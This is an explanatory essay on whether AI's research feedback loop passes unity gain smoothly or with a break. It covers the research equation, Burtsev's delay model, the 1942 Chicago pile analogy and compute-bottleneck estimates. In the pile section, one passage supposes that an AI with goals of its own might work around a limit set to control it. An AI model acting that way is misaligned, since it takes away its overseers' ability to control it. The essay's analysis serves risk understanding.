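# Does AI's research feedback loop pass unity gain smoothly or with a break?

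## What does it mean for AI's research feedback loop to reach unity gain?

AI companies use their current AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write and debug code, propose experiments, analyse results and generate training data. Some of that work goes into a successor, and if the successor is better at research, it contributes more to the system after it. This is a feedback loop because the output of the process becomes an input. Most technologies have such a loop (steelworks need steel tools), so the strength of AI's loop matters more than its existence.

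The gain of a feedback loop is the size of a signal after one trip around the loop, relative to its size at the start. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, for example, each echo is fainter than the last if the gain is below one, and louder if the gain is above one, until the amplifier reaches its limit. Unity gain, a gain of exactly one, is the threshold between fading and growing. In AI research, it is the point above which progress keeps speeding up even if no more people, chips or other outside inputs are added. Economists call this condition self-sustaining acceleration.

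### Good's argument and the echoes

The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

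Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His reasoning makes it plausible that each machine improves on its maker, but doesn't establish by how much. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument and finds that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis might fail if, for example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its maker, as Good supposed, but the increases would never add up to more than 20 per cent.

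Returns might shrink like this because researchers take the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also object that the loop may run short of some input that better AI does not supply.

Chalmers's halving series is a loop with a gain of 0.5. If each improvement leads to G further improvements of the same proportional size, where G is the gain, then one improvement from outside produces a total of 1 + G + G² + G³ + …, which equals 1/(1−G) when G is below 1. The total is 2 at G = 0.5, with half of it coming from feedback, and 10 at G = 0.9, with nine-tenths coming from feedback. At G = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

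The sum leaves out the delay before each echo returns. This delay, the generation time, is how long an improvement takes to pass once around the loop and come back as better research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses half a year as a plausible figure in its simulations.

### The research equation

To turn the echoes into something measurable, economists borrow an equation from the theory of economic growth:

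dA/dt = R^λ A^φ

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given AI capability, so it doubles when the computation needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI labour and experiments.

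The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to putting in more research effort at once. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement; below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects the next step. Earlier discoveries can raise φ by serving as tools or lower it by using up the easy ideas. At φ = 1, constant effort gives constant percentage growth. Below 1, constant effort gives a growth rate that falls as A rises. Older industries are in this range. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

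How much more research? The percentage growth rate of A is R^λ A^(φ−1). For it to hold steady, λ times the growth of R must equal (1−φ) times the growth of A. Rearranging gives the returns to research effort:

r = λ/(1−φ)

This is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that one per cent growth in research effort sustains in the long run. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and a research effort growing by 10 per cent a year sustains growth of 12 per cent a year in efficiency. (Those values are only for illustration; published estimates of r fall on both sides of one.)

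So far all the extra effort has come from outside. In the loop, some of it comes from A itself, because better algorithms mean more and better AI labour on the same chips. Let R rise as A^θ. The exponent θ (theta) is an elasticity, the percentage change in research effort that a one per cent change in efficiency causes. Put A^θ in place of R, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λθ+φ−1). It rises with A if λθ is larger than 1−φ, in other words if

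G = rθ

is above one.

This is the same G as in the echoes. Suppose a new grant permanently raises research effort by 1 per cent. On its own, this raises A by r per cent in the long run. The better AI then adds rθ = G per cent to research effort, which raises A by a further Gr per cent, and so on. Together, the rounds raise A by r/(1−G) per cent.

Burtsev derives the same ratio differently, by asking whether a small disturbance to a research system grows or dies out. The answer depends on a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one for an epidemic, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. In the symbols used here, that is λθ/(1−φ). Cunningham and colleagues split θ further into the effect of efficiency on AI capability and the effect of capability on research effort. The agreement suggests that the threshold doesn't depend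 on one author's setup, though both treatments assume that a single number can represent AI's ability to do research.

### What "r above one" takes for granted

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often use a simpler test, whether r is above one. This test suits a software-only loop with full automation, where AI improves algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed, and can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people.

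*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the test with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. By the definition above, r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

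Both cases assume that AI does all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which makes θ equal to one and G equal to r. If human labour still limited part of the work in the second case, doubling efficiency might raise research effort by only 41 per cent, which corresponds to a θ of 0.5. The second doubling would still need three papers, but it would take 2.1 months, slightly longer than the first. Although r would still be 1.7, the gain would be about 0.85, and progress would slow down.

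Telling whether the loop passes unity gain requires estimates of both r and θ. If r is 1.7, the loop passes unity gain once θ exceeds about 0.58, but if r is 0.63, even full automation isn't enough. θ = 1 is a convenient benchmark, but θ could be higher, since algorithms that make AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper could raise research effort faster than efficiency.

### Automation, superintelligence and infinity

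Those two cases distinguish unity gain from full automation, because the loop can be fully automated with a gain below one, or its gain can pass one while people still do work that matters.

Burtsev stresses that reaching unity gain depends on the structure of the research process, not on a particular level of intelligence. Chalmers noted that a self-improving series could in principle start from a system well below human level. Feedback can also speed progress toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without reaching unity gain. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the gain never reaches one, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74. (Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so only the direction of the effect is meaningful.) Cunningham and colleagues add that the abilities that speed up algorithm design may be narrow. Efficiency could then accelerate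 while AI's usefulness in the wider economy did not.

Passing unity gain does not guarantee growth to infinity. If G stayed constant above one, the research equation would give infinite efficiency at a finite date. In Forethought's explosive case, the doublings keep getting shorter and efficiency becomes infinite at month eight. But G > 1 describes only one moment, and both exponents and θ can change as A rises. In Burtsev's model, the gain falls back towards zero as research nears the limit of what a given approach can deliver.

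The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes much confusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that some people use it for any feedback at all, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for fully autonomous improvement. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" sense, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up at a compounding rate.

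A value of G means little until one knows which inputs count as outside the loop. Burtsev shows that several laboratories, each with a gain below one, can have a gain above one together if they learn enough from each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) widens the loop further to include the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, and suspects that a closed loop without fresh signals would produce noise, like the microphone. That is a reason to expect a low θ wherever no automatic check can separate good research from bad.

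### Four kinds of break

"Discontinuity" has four meanings here, and a change can fit one but none of the others, so whether the crossing is a discontinuity depends on which meaning is used.

The plainest kind of break is a jump in capability. The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts ten years of progress at once as moderate and a hundred as large. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, while the ratings of chess programs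 from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of even ten years. This measure sets a high bar for a fast-moving field. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of 1,024, and an overnight tenfold leap would amount to only 3.3 years.

Growth can also change pace abruptly while the level stays continuous. Suppose efficiency doubles every twelve months until the end of June and every three months from the first of July. Efficiency doesn't jump on the first of July, but it starts growing four times as fast. AI Impacts found changes of pace in the historical record too. For example, after the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

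A third possibility is that the growth rate stops falling and starts rising while outside inputs stay fixed. For example, the efficiency of a laboratory with the same staff and chips throughout might grow by 40 per cent one year, then by 38, 37, 38 and 40 per cent in the following years. The laboratory passes unity gain, by definition, when its growth rate turns from falling to rising, even though neither its efficiency nor the growth rate has jumped. A long acceleration doesn't need a jump either. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the example of human population, which grew faster as more people had more ideas for feeding more people. The doubling from 200 million took about 1,100 years, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

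Finally, a change can be too fast to respond to, which depends as much on the responder as on the technology. Suppose a regulator needs eighteen months to write a rule. In that time, efficiency rises 2.8-fold if it doubles every year and 512-fold if it doubles every two months. Forethought worries that an explosion would be too fast in this sense, and its analysis assumes no sudden jump in capability. This kind of break doesn't require a gain above one. In Forethought's example of a fully automated loop with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer. Progress slows from the start, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

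## What changes at the moment the gain passes one?

Cunningham and colleagues describe three courses that progress can take in a laboratory whose AI improves for years while its researchers, chips and budget stay the same. The course depends on how much a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement. As efficiency rises, its growth rate falls if the speed-up is less than 1 per cent, stays constant if it is exactly 1 per cent, and rises if it is more than 1 per cent. The last case is self-sustaining acceleration.

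In the slowing case, called "fizzling out", growth slows very gradually if the gain is near the threshold. Take a laboratory whose efficiency is growing at a rate of 0.5 a year (a doubling every 17 months), with λ and φ both equal to 0.5. If outside inputs stay fixed, the research equation gives a growth rate after eight years of 0.42 with a gain of 0.9, and 0.63 with a gain of 1.1. With a gain of exactly one, the rate is still 0.5, but a real laboratory would only pass through that value.

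### Multiplying along loops and adding across them

Cunningham and colleagues draw the research process as a diagram of arrows, each with its own elasticity, to find out which course applies. The strength of a single loop is the product of its elasticities. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.2 per cent, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

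The contributions of separate loops add together. The effect of past discoveries on later ones, φ, counts as a separate loop, so a φ of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the AI loop's 0.4. The total is 0.9, so growth slows at fixed inputs. The gain, G, is the AI loop's 0.4 divided by the 0.5 it would need to keep growth steady, or 0.8. The total and G differ in size, but they always pass one together.

Elasticities multiply along a loop, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. If human review let through only a quarter of what better AI could contribute, the 0.2 in the example would fall to 0.05 and the loop's strength would drop to 0.1. The strengths of separate loops add, so several weak loops can together pass one. If AI also wrote training data that made its successors better researchers, and this loop had a strength of 0.15, the total in the original example would reach 1.05.

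Money can create more feedback loops, as when revenue from better AI buys more chips, even without any new algorithm. Once chips and data accumulate alongside algorithms, the test is no longer a simple sum of elasticities but whether the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities is above one. This eigenvalue is roughly the strength of the whole network's feedback in its fastest-growing direction. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* derives this condition, and its simulation reaches infinite growth within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation includes money and hardware in the loop, so it can't show what a software-only loop would do.

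The elasticities can also change as research advances. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, producing temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI improves only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that process saves about 0.5 per cent of the total computation. Once the process is ten times as efficient, it accounts for an eleventh of the remaining computation, and a further 1 per cent improvement saves only 0.09 per cent of what remains. Even if AI eliminated the computation it uses, overall efficiency would only double. A laboratory could therefore pass unity gain by improving such a process, then fall back below it before overall efficiency had doubled.

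### When outside inputs keep growing

Real AI companies don't hold their inputs fixed. They hire people and buy chips every year. Let these outside inputs raise research effort at a rate n. The loop adds θ times the growth rate of efficiency, g, so research effort grows at n + θg in total. Steady progress requires efficiency to grow r times as fast as research effort:

g = r(n + θg)

Solving for g, and writing G for rθ, gives

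g = rn/(1−G)

Without the loop, the steady rate would be rn. The loop multiplies it by 1/(1−G), the same factor as for the echoes, so a gain of 0.9 makes progress ten times as fast. A loop can therefore transform AI research even if its gain stays below one. At a gain of one or more, the equation has no steady rate, and growth keeps accelerating for as long as the gain stays there.

This looks like a sharp divide, because the formula goes to infinity at G = 1. But the formula describes where growth ends up, and getting there takes time. Here is an original calculation, with numbers chosen for illustration. Let λ and φ be 0.5 again, which makes r equal to one, and let outside inputs grow at 0.5 a year. Efficiency starts out growing at 0.5 a year with no feedback. When A equals 1, θ switches on. (Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the switch itself does not change research effort.) The annual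 growth rates are then:

| Years after the switch | No feedback | G = 0.9 | G = 1 | G = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 10.2 |

After three years, efficiency doubles about every nine months in the laboratory with a gain of 0.9 and every seven months in the one with a gain of 1.1, so someone who saw only one of them would struggle to tell which it was. After eight years, the doubling times are 3.7 months and 25 days. The growth rate above unity becomes infinite at about 9.6 years, while the rate below unity approaches a steady 5 a year. Some limit that the equation leaves out would presumably slow the laboratory above unity before its growth became infinite, since its efficiency would already have risen about 700 million times by year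 eight.

The two laboratories start out so alike because growing outside inputs cause most of the early acceleration. In this example, the growth rate rises by a proportion of 0.25 − 0.5(1−G)g a year. The 0.25 comes from outside inputs and is the same in both laboratories. Only the other term depends on which side of unity the loop is on. It starts at just 0.025, subtracted below unity and added above it, but becomes important later because it grows with g.

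While inputs are growing, acceleration is poor evidence that the gain has passed one. In the laboratory with a gain of 0.9, growth accelerates for years and takes almost nine years to get halfway to its steady rate. Holding inputs fixed would distinguish a gain above one from a gain below one, but no company has a commercial reason to run that experiment.

The transition also distorts a common way of measuring r. On a steady path, r equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use this ratio in their rough calibration, which puts today's loop below the threshold, but they don't expect it to hold if feedback pushes research off that path. In the example with a gain of 0.9, the ratio would be 0.70 after three years, although the true value of r is one.

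### Burtsev's delay equation

In that calculation, better AI helps research as soon as it exists. Burtsev instead builds the generation time into a model of AI capability, x. The model measures x on a logarithmic scale, so the speed of x corresponds to a growth rate. That speed is a baseline pace multiplied by a factor that shrinks as research gets harder and by a boost from the AI that existed one generation time earlier.

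The reproduction number, Burtsev's version of G, is χa/σ. The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in capability would boost research if researchers could use all of it. Operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction left after evaluation, training and deployment. Hardening, σ (sigma), is how fast the productivity of research declines as capability rises. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75.

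To see whether feedback amplifies or fades, Burtsev considers a laboratory that gets slightly ahead of its expected path, perhaps through a lucky discovery. Call its lead ξ (xi). If v is the speed of progress and τ (tau) the generation time, the lead changes at the rate

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t−τ)

The σ term reduces the laboratory's lead because being ahead means working on harder problems. The χa term adds back to the lead because the laboratory also had slightly better AI one generation ago.

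Now suppose that the lead grows at a constant rate s, with a negative s meaning that it shrinks. The equation then requires

s + vσ = vχa e^(−sτ)

As s increases, the left-hand side rises and the right-hand side falls, so they are equal at just one real value of s, known as the dominant root. If χa equals σ, that value is zero. Raise χa a little and the root moves a little above zero. It doesn't leap to a new value, which is why Burtsev describes the root as passing smoothly through zero. Close to the threshold it is approximately

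s ≈ vσ(G−1)/(1 + vσGτ)

A lead grows very slowly when G is just above one. The generation time and v affect how quickly the lead grows or fades, but not where the threshold is. More staff or chips can speed up progress without moving G across that threshold.

### Crossing unity without a takeoff

Burtsev simulates how this would affect AI progress over the coming decades. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current approach to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. The generation time is half a year, and closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards one. Only the parameter a differs between scenarios. The peak gains in the table follow from the model's formula.

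| Scenario | a | Peak gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The weakly supercritical scenario is the most relevant to the crossing. Its gain starts at 0.75, passes one when capability is about 0.11, and drops back below one at about 0.30, well before AGI. Burtsev notes that there is no obvious takeoff. If the half-year delay is left out, the formulas give a rate of progress about 2 per cent below its starting level when the gain first passes one, and about 1 per cent below it when the gain drops back. The period above unity speeds up research by less than 2 per cent. It lasts about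 five years, and even at its peak a small lead would take more than a century to double.

Without feedback, research in this scenario would slow to about half its original pace at a capability of 0.30. Feedback cancels almost all of that slowdown, which brings AGI forward by 11 years and superintelligence by 71. The benefit builds up both below and above the threshold, and the laboratory keeps it after the gain drops back.

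The dates are illustrative. Burtsev set the 24 years without feedback to match surveys of experts, but had no direct estimates for a, for the rise in closure or for how research gets harder. The choice of closure also helps make the crossing gentle. The two fastest scenarios start with gains of 1.5 and 3.75, so neither shows a crossing from below. With these settings, a gain that starts below one can't peak above about 1.4. If closure began near zero and then rose steeply, for instance because AI suddenly became reliable enough to work without human checks, the gain could climb from well below one to well above it much faster. The root would still pass smoothly through zero, but it wouldn't stay near zero for long.

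### The nuclear pile of 1942

A nuclear reactor shows more dramatically what a threshold can do. The first one was a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it emits neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next generation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses k to illustrate the returns that AI might get from improving itself. He adds in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy, since an intelligence explosion need not resemble a pile of uranium. The comparison is still worth testing because people who worry about a sudden crossing often have something like it in mind.

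Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile was far from inert below the threshold, although Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, describes a quick transition from an "essentially inert" pile to an extremely reactive one. Fermi, who led the experiment, had a foil of the metal indium placed near the centre of the growing pile to measure its neutrons. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54, a nearly 300-fold rise before the pile could sustain a reaction. The pile's growth in size would explain only a sevenfold increase. Most of the rest came from chains of fission that multiplied the uranium's natural neutrons before dying out. The same multiplication, by 1/(1−G) for a gain of G, speeds up AI research below unity gain.

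Fermi's pile crossed the threshold slowly. At layer 57, with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium removed, the pile's k was 1.0006. Yudkowsky reports that the neutron level then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Fermi shut the reaction down. Fermi himself reported a doubling time of about a minute with all the cadmium out. The pile responded even more slowly closer to the threshold, taking about four hours when one of the control strips was a centimetre from its critical position, whether k was just above or just below one. In Burtsev's equation, leads likewise hardly grow or fade when the gain is near one.

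The reaction grew slowly near the threshold largely because of a small minority of neutrons. More than 99 per cent of neutrons emerge almost instantly when an atom splits, but about 0.6 per cent come from the later decay of the fragments, after anything from a fraction of a second to minutes. At a k of 1.0006, the instant or "prompt" neutrons alone gave a multiplication factor of only 0.9946, so each chain would have died out without the delayed neutrons. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons emerged. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, around a thousand times as fast.

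A pile therefore has two thresholds. Once k passes one, the reaction grows on the timescale of the delayed neutrons. When k is about 0.65 per cent higher, the reaction becomes "prompt critical" and no longer depends on them to grow. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases its warning on this narrow margin, because a reaction that has only just become useful is already close to exploding.

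Feedback in AI research also travels at different speeds. A better coding tool might help researchers within days, but an improvement that requires a new model takes effect only after a training run, and one that requires new chip factories takes years. Suppose quick loops contribute 0.5 to the gain and slow ones 0.55. The total is above one, but the slow loops limit how fast progress accelerates. The quick loops could sustain acceleration alone only if their contribution reached one. In the pile, slow feedback was such a small share of the total that the two thresholds almost coincided. If slow loops carried half of the feedback in AI research, the total gain would have to reach two before the quick loops were self-sustaining. The pile's margin was narrow because of the properties of uranium, while AI's depends on a split between quick and slow feedback that no one has yet measured.

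Yudkowsky's account, which made the pile comparison well known, fits this reading because it places the explosive case well above a gain of one. If k is much less than one, research by AI runs into such steep diminishing returns that it changes little. If k is slightly above one, he imagines a gradual, continuous increase in economic growth, over a period that gives people some chance to react. His "intelligence explosion" requires prompt k to be significantly greater than one, in an AI that can reinvest its gains without first building new chip factories.

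The comparison is also misleading about what grows. At a k of one, the number of neutrons holds steady, and at a k of 1.0006 it grows exponentially at a constant rate. At unity gain, AI's growth rate holds steady, so efficiency is already growing exponentially, and above unity the growth rate itself rises. The crossing is harder to notice in AI than in the pile because progress is rapid on both sides of it, but what follows could be more extreme. Yudkowsky also mentions that uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals of its own might work around a limit.

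*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics in advance. That understanding was essential, but measurement during construction protected the team from an error in the calculations. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the multiplication factors calculated beforehand were too low, so the pile reached criticality when only partly complete. Fermi estimated the error at 0.003 or 0.004, several times the final excess of 0.0006 and about half the distance to prompt criticality. The team plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical point, saw it heading for zero at about layer 56, and kept cadmium in the pile as they approached. AI developers have no comparable way to measure G, and no way to adjust it as finely as control rods adjust a pile.

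Finally, nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power. Grace points out that this happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no alternative in between, and that it had little to do with the threshold in a pile. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI, so it would be a mistake to assume from the nuclear case that AI will make a similar jump.

### Which kind of break this is

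In these models, when the gain passes one at fixed inputs, the growth rate stops falling and starts rising. This is a break in the third sense set out earlier. Neither capability nor its growth rate jumps. In the worked example, even an instantaneous change in θ left the growth rate at 0.5 and changed only how it moved afterwards.

Part of this smoothness comes from the assumptions. Every equation here makes research effort a smooth function of efficiency, so a jump has to come from outside the equations. Burtsev allows for one source, a scientific breakthrough that suddenly raises the limit of what the current approach can achieve. In the weakly supercritical scenario, the gain has fallen back to about 0.75 at the AGI threshold. If a breakthrough then raised the limit by half, the formulas imply that the gain would jump to about 1.5 and progress would immediately become 78 per cent faster.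 The breakthrough would cause both the crossing of unity and the simultaneous jump in the growth rate. Burtsev expects that successive breakthroughs could produce several separate periods with the gain above one.

Whether people can respond in time depends on how far the gain rises above one and how long it stays there. The regulator described earlier needs eighteen months to write a rule. In the worked example, efficiency rises 2.4-fold during the first eighteen months with a gain of 0.9, and 2.5-fold with a gain of 1.1. In the eighteen months before year eight, it rises 21-fold with a gain of 0.9 and about 20,000-fold with a gain of 1.1. Even the 21-fold rise would leave most rules out of date.

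## Can a shortage of computing power keep the gain below one?

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they test a change to a model's structure or training data by training one model with the change and one without it, then comparing the two. Every such test takes computing power, or compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes ideas and compute as inputs that limit each other. Researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas are good, and compute is useful only when they have ideas to test.

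A shortage of computing power could hold back a software-only loop. Better algorithms would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, but it might still manage only a hundred large experiments a month. Going from ten researchers to a hundred would help a lot, because each experiment would get more thought beforehand, but going from one million to ten million might hardly help at all. In the formula G = rθ, a shortage of computing power means a low θ.

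### How a ceiling arises

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

R = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour. Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. (Burtsev uses the same letter for something else.)

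If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. At σ = 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1 and L^ρ is 1/L, which halves with each doubling of labour. After a few doublings, labour's term is close to zero. Research effort can't rise above γ^(1/ρ) × K, and only more compute can raise that ceiling. If σ is above one, ρ is positive, and labour's term grows until it is much larger than compute's.

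The table shows one case below one and one above it. In both, compute stays at 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and r is 1.7, as in Forethought's explosive example. AI does all the research, so labour grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency. θ is labour's share of the sum inside the brackets.

| AI labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Gain, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 2 | Gain, σ = 2 |
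|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.34 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.19 | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 0.10 | 6.25 | 1.36 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0 | No limit | 1.70 |

With σ at 0.5, the first doubling of labour adds 33 per cent to research effort, the second 20 per cent and the third 11 per cent. Even sixteen times the labour doesn't double research effort. With σ at 2, each doubling adds a larger percentage than the last, and the gain passes one just after the first doubling.

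The case σ = 1 lies between these, and there the formula becomes a product of powers. Tadepalli uses a model of this kind by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Every doubling of labour speeds up progress by 46 per cent, however much labour there already is. There is no ceiling, but θ stays at 0.55, so the gain passes one only if r is above about 1.8.

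Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in the long run. In the symbols used here, it is λθ + φ > 1, where θ takes its long-run value: zero if σ is below one, 1−γ if σ is exactly one, and one if σ is above one. With σ below one, the condition becomes φ > 1, which they find implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to produce explosive growth.

That is a result about where growth ends up, and a loop can be above unity for a while on the way. Let ρ be −0.2, which is a σ of about 0.83, and let r be 3. With equal weights, the gain starts at 1.5 and stays above one until AI labour has grown 32-fold. A shortage of compute can therefore do two different things. It can keep the gain below one throughout, or it can end an acceleration that has already begun. (Human labour could be the scarce input instead, if some research tasks resist automation.)

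### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. A company that minimizes the cost of its research buys more of whatever has become cheaper. In their model, if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the company raises its research compute per employee by σ per cent. Plotting compute per employee against this relative wage, on logarithmic scales, gives a line whose slope is σ.

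The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, for a total of 27 observations. The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour seemed to replace compute easily. On that estimate, a shortage of compute wouldn't stop a software-only loop.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and that the raw amount of compute may matter less. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow. They therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, times a factor for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate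 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

The same purchases can support opposite conclusions because one version uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. The price of a unit of compute fell a long way relative to wages while companies shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a single frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Since companies spent a growing share on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably can't replace compute with labour.

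Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways:

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, which overstates the similarity in the raw-compute column. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out values below one either. The frontier-experiments column stays near or below zero throughout.

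That steadiness is weaker evidence than it appears. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they applied a single ratio to every company in every year. The ratio came from a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which makes a close fit almost automatic.

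Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts don't separate researchers from operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips some companies were using, and they treat all labour as equally skilled. Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how the company allocates its compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

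They don't settle on either version. The data for raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the regression changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were right.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run 100 experiments a year, each using a hundredth of the compute that goes into its best model. Then its algorithms become twice as efficient. It could train test models as capable as the old ones with half the compute, and so run 200 experiments a year. Or it could keep each experiment at a hundredth of the compute used for its best model. It would then still run 100 a year, because the best model uses as much compute as before and has become more capable.

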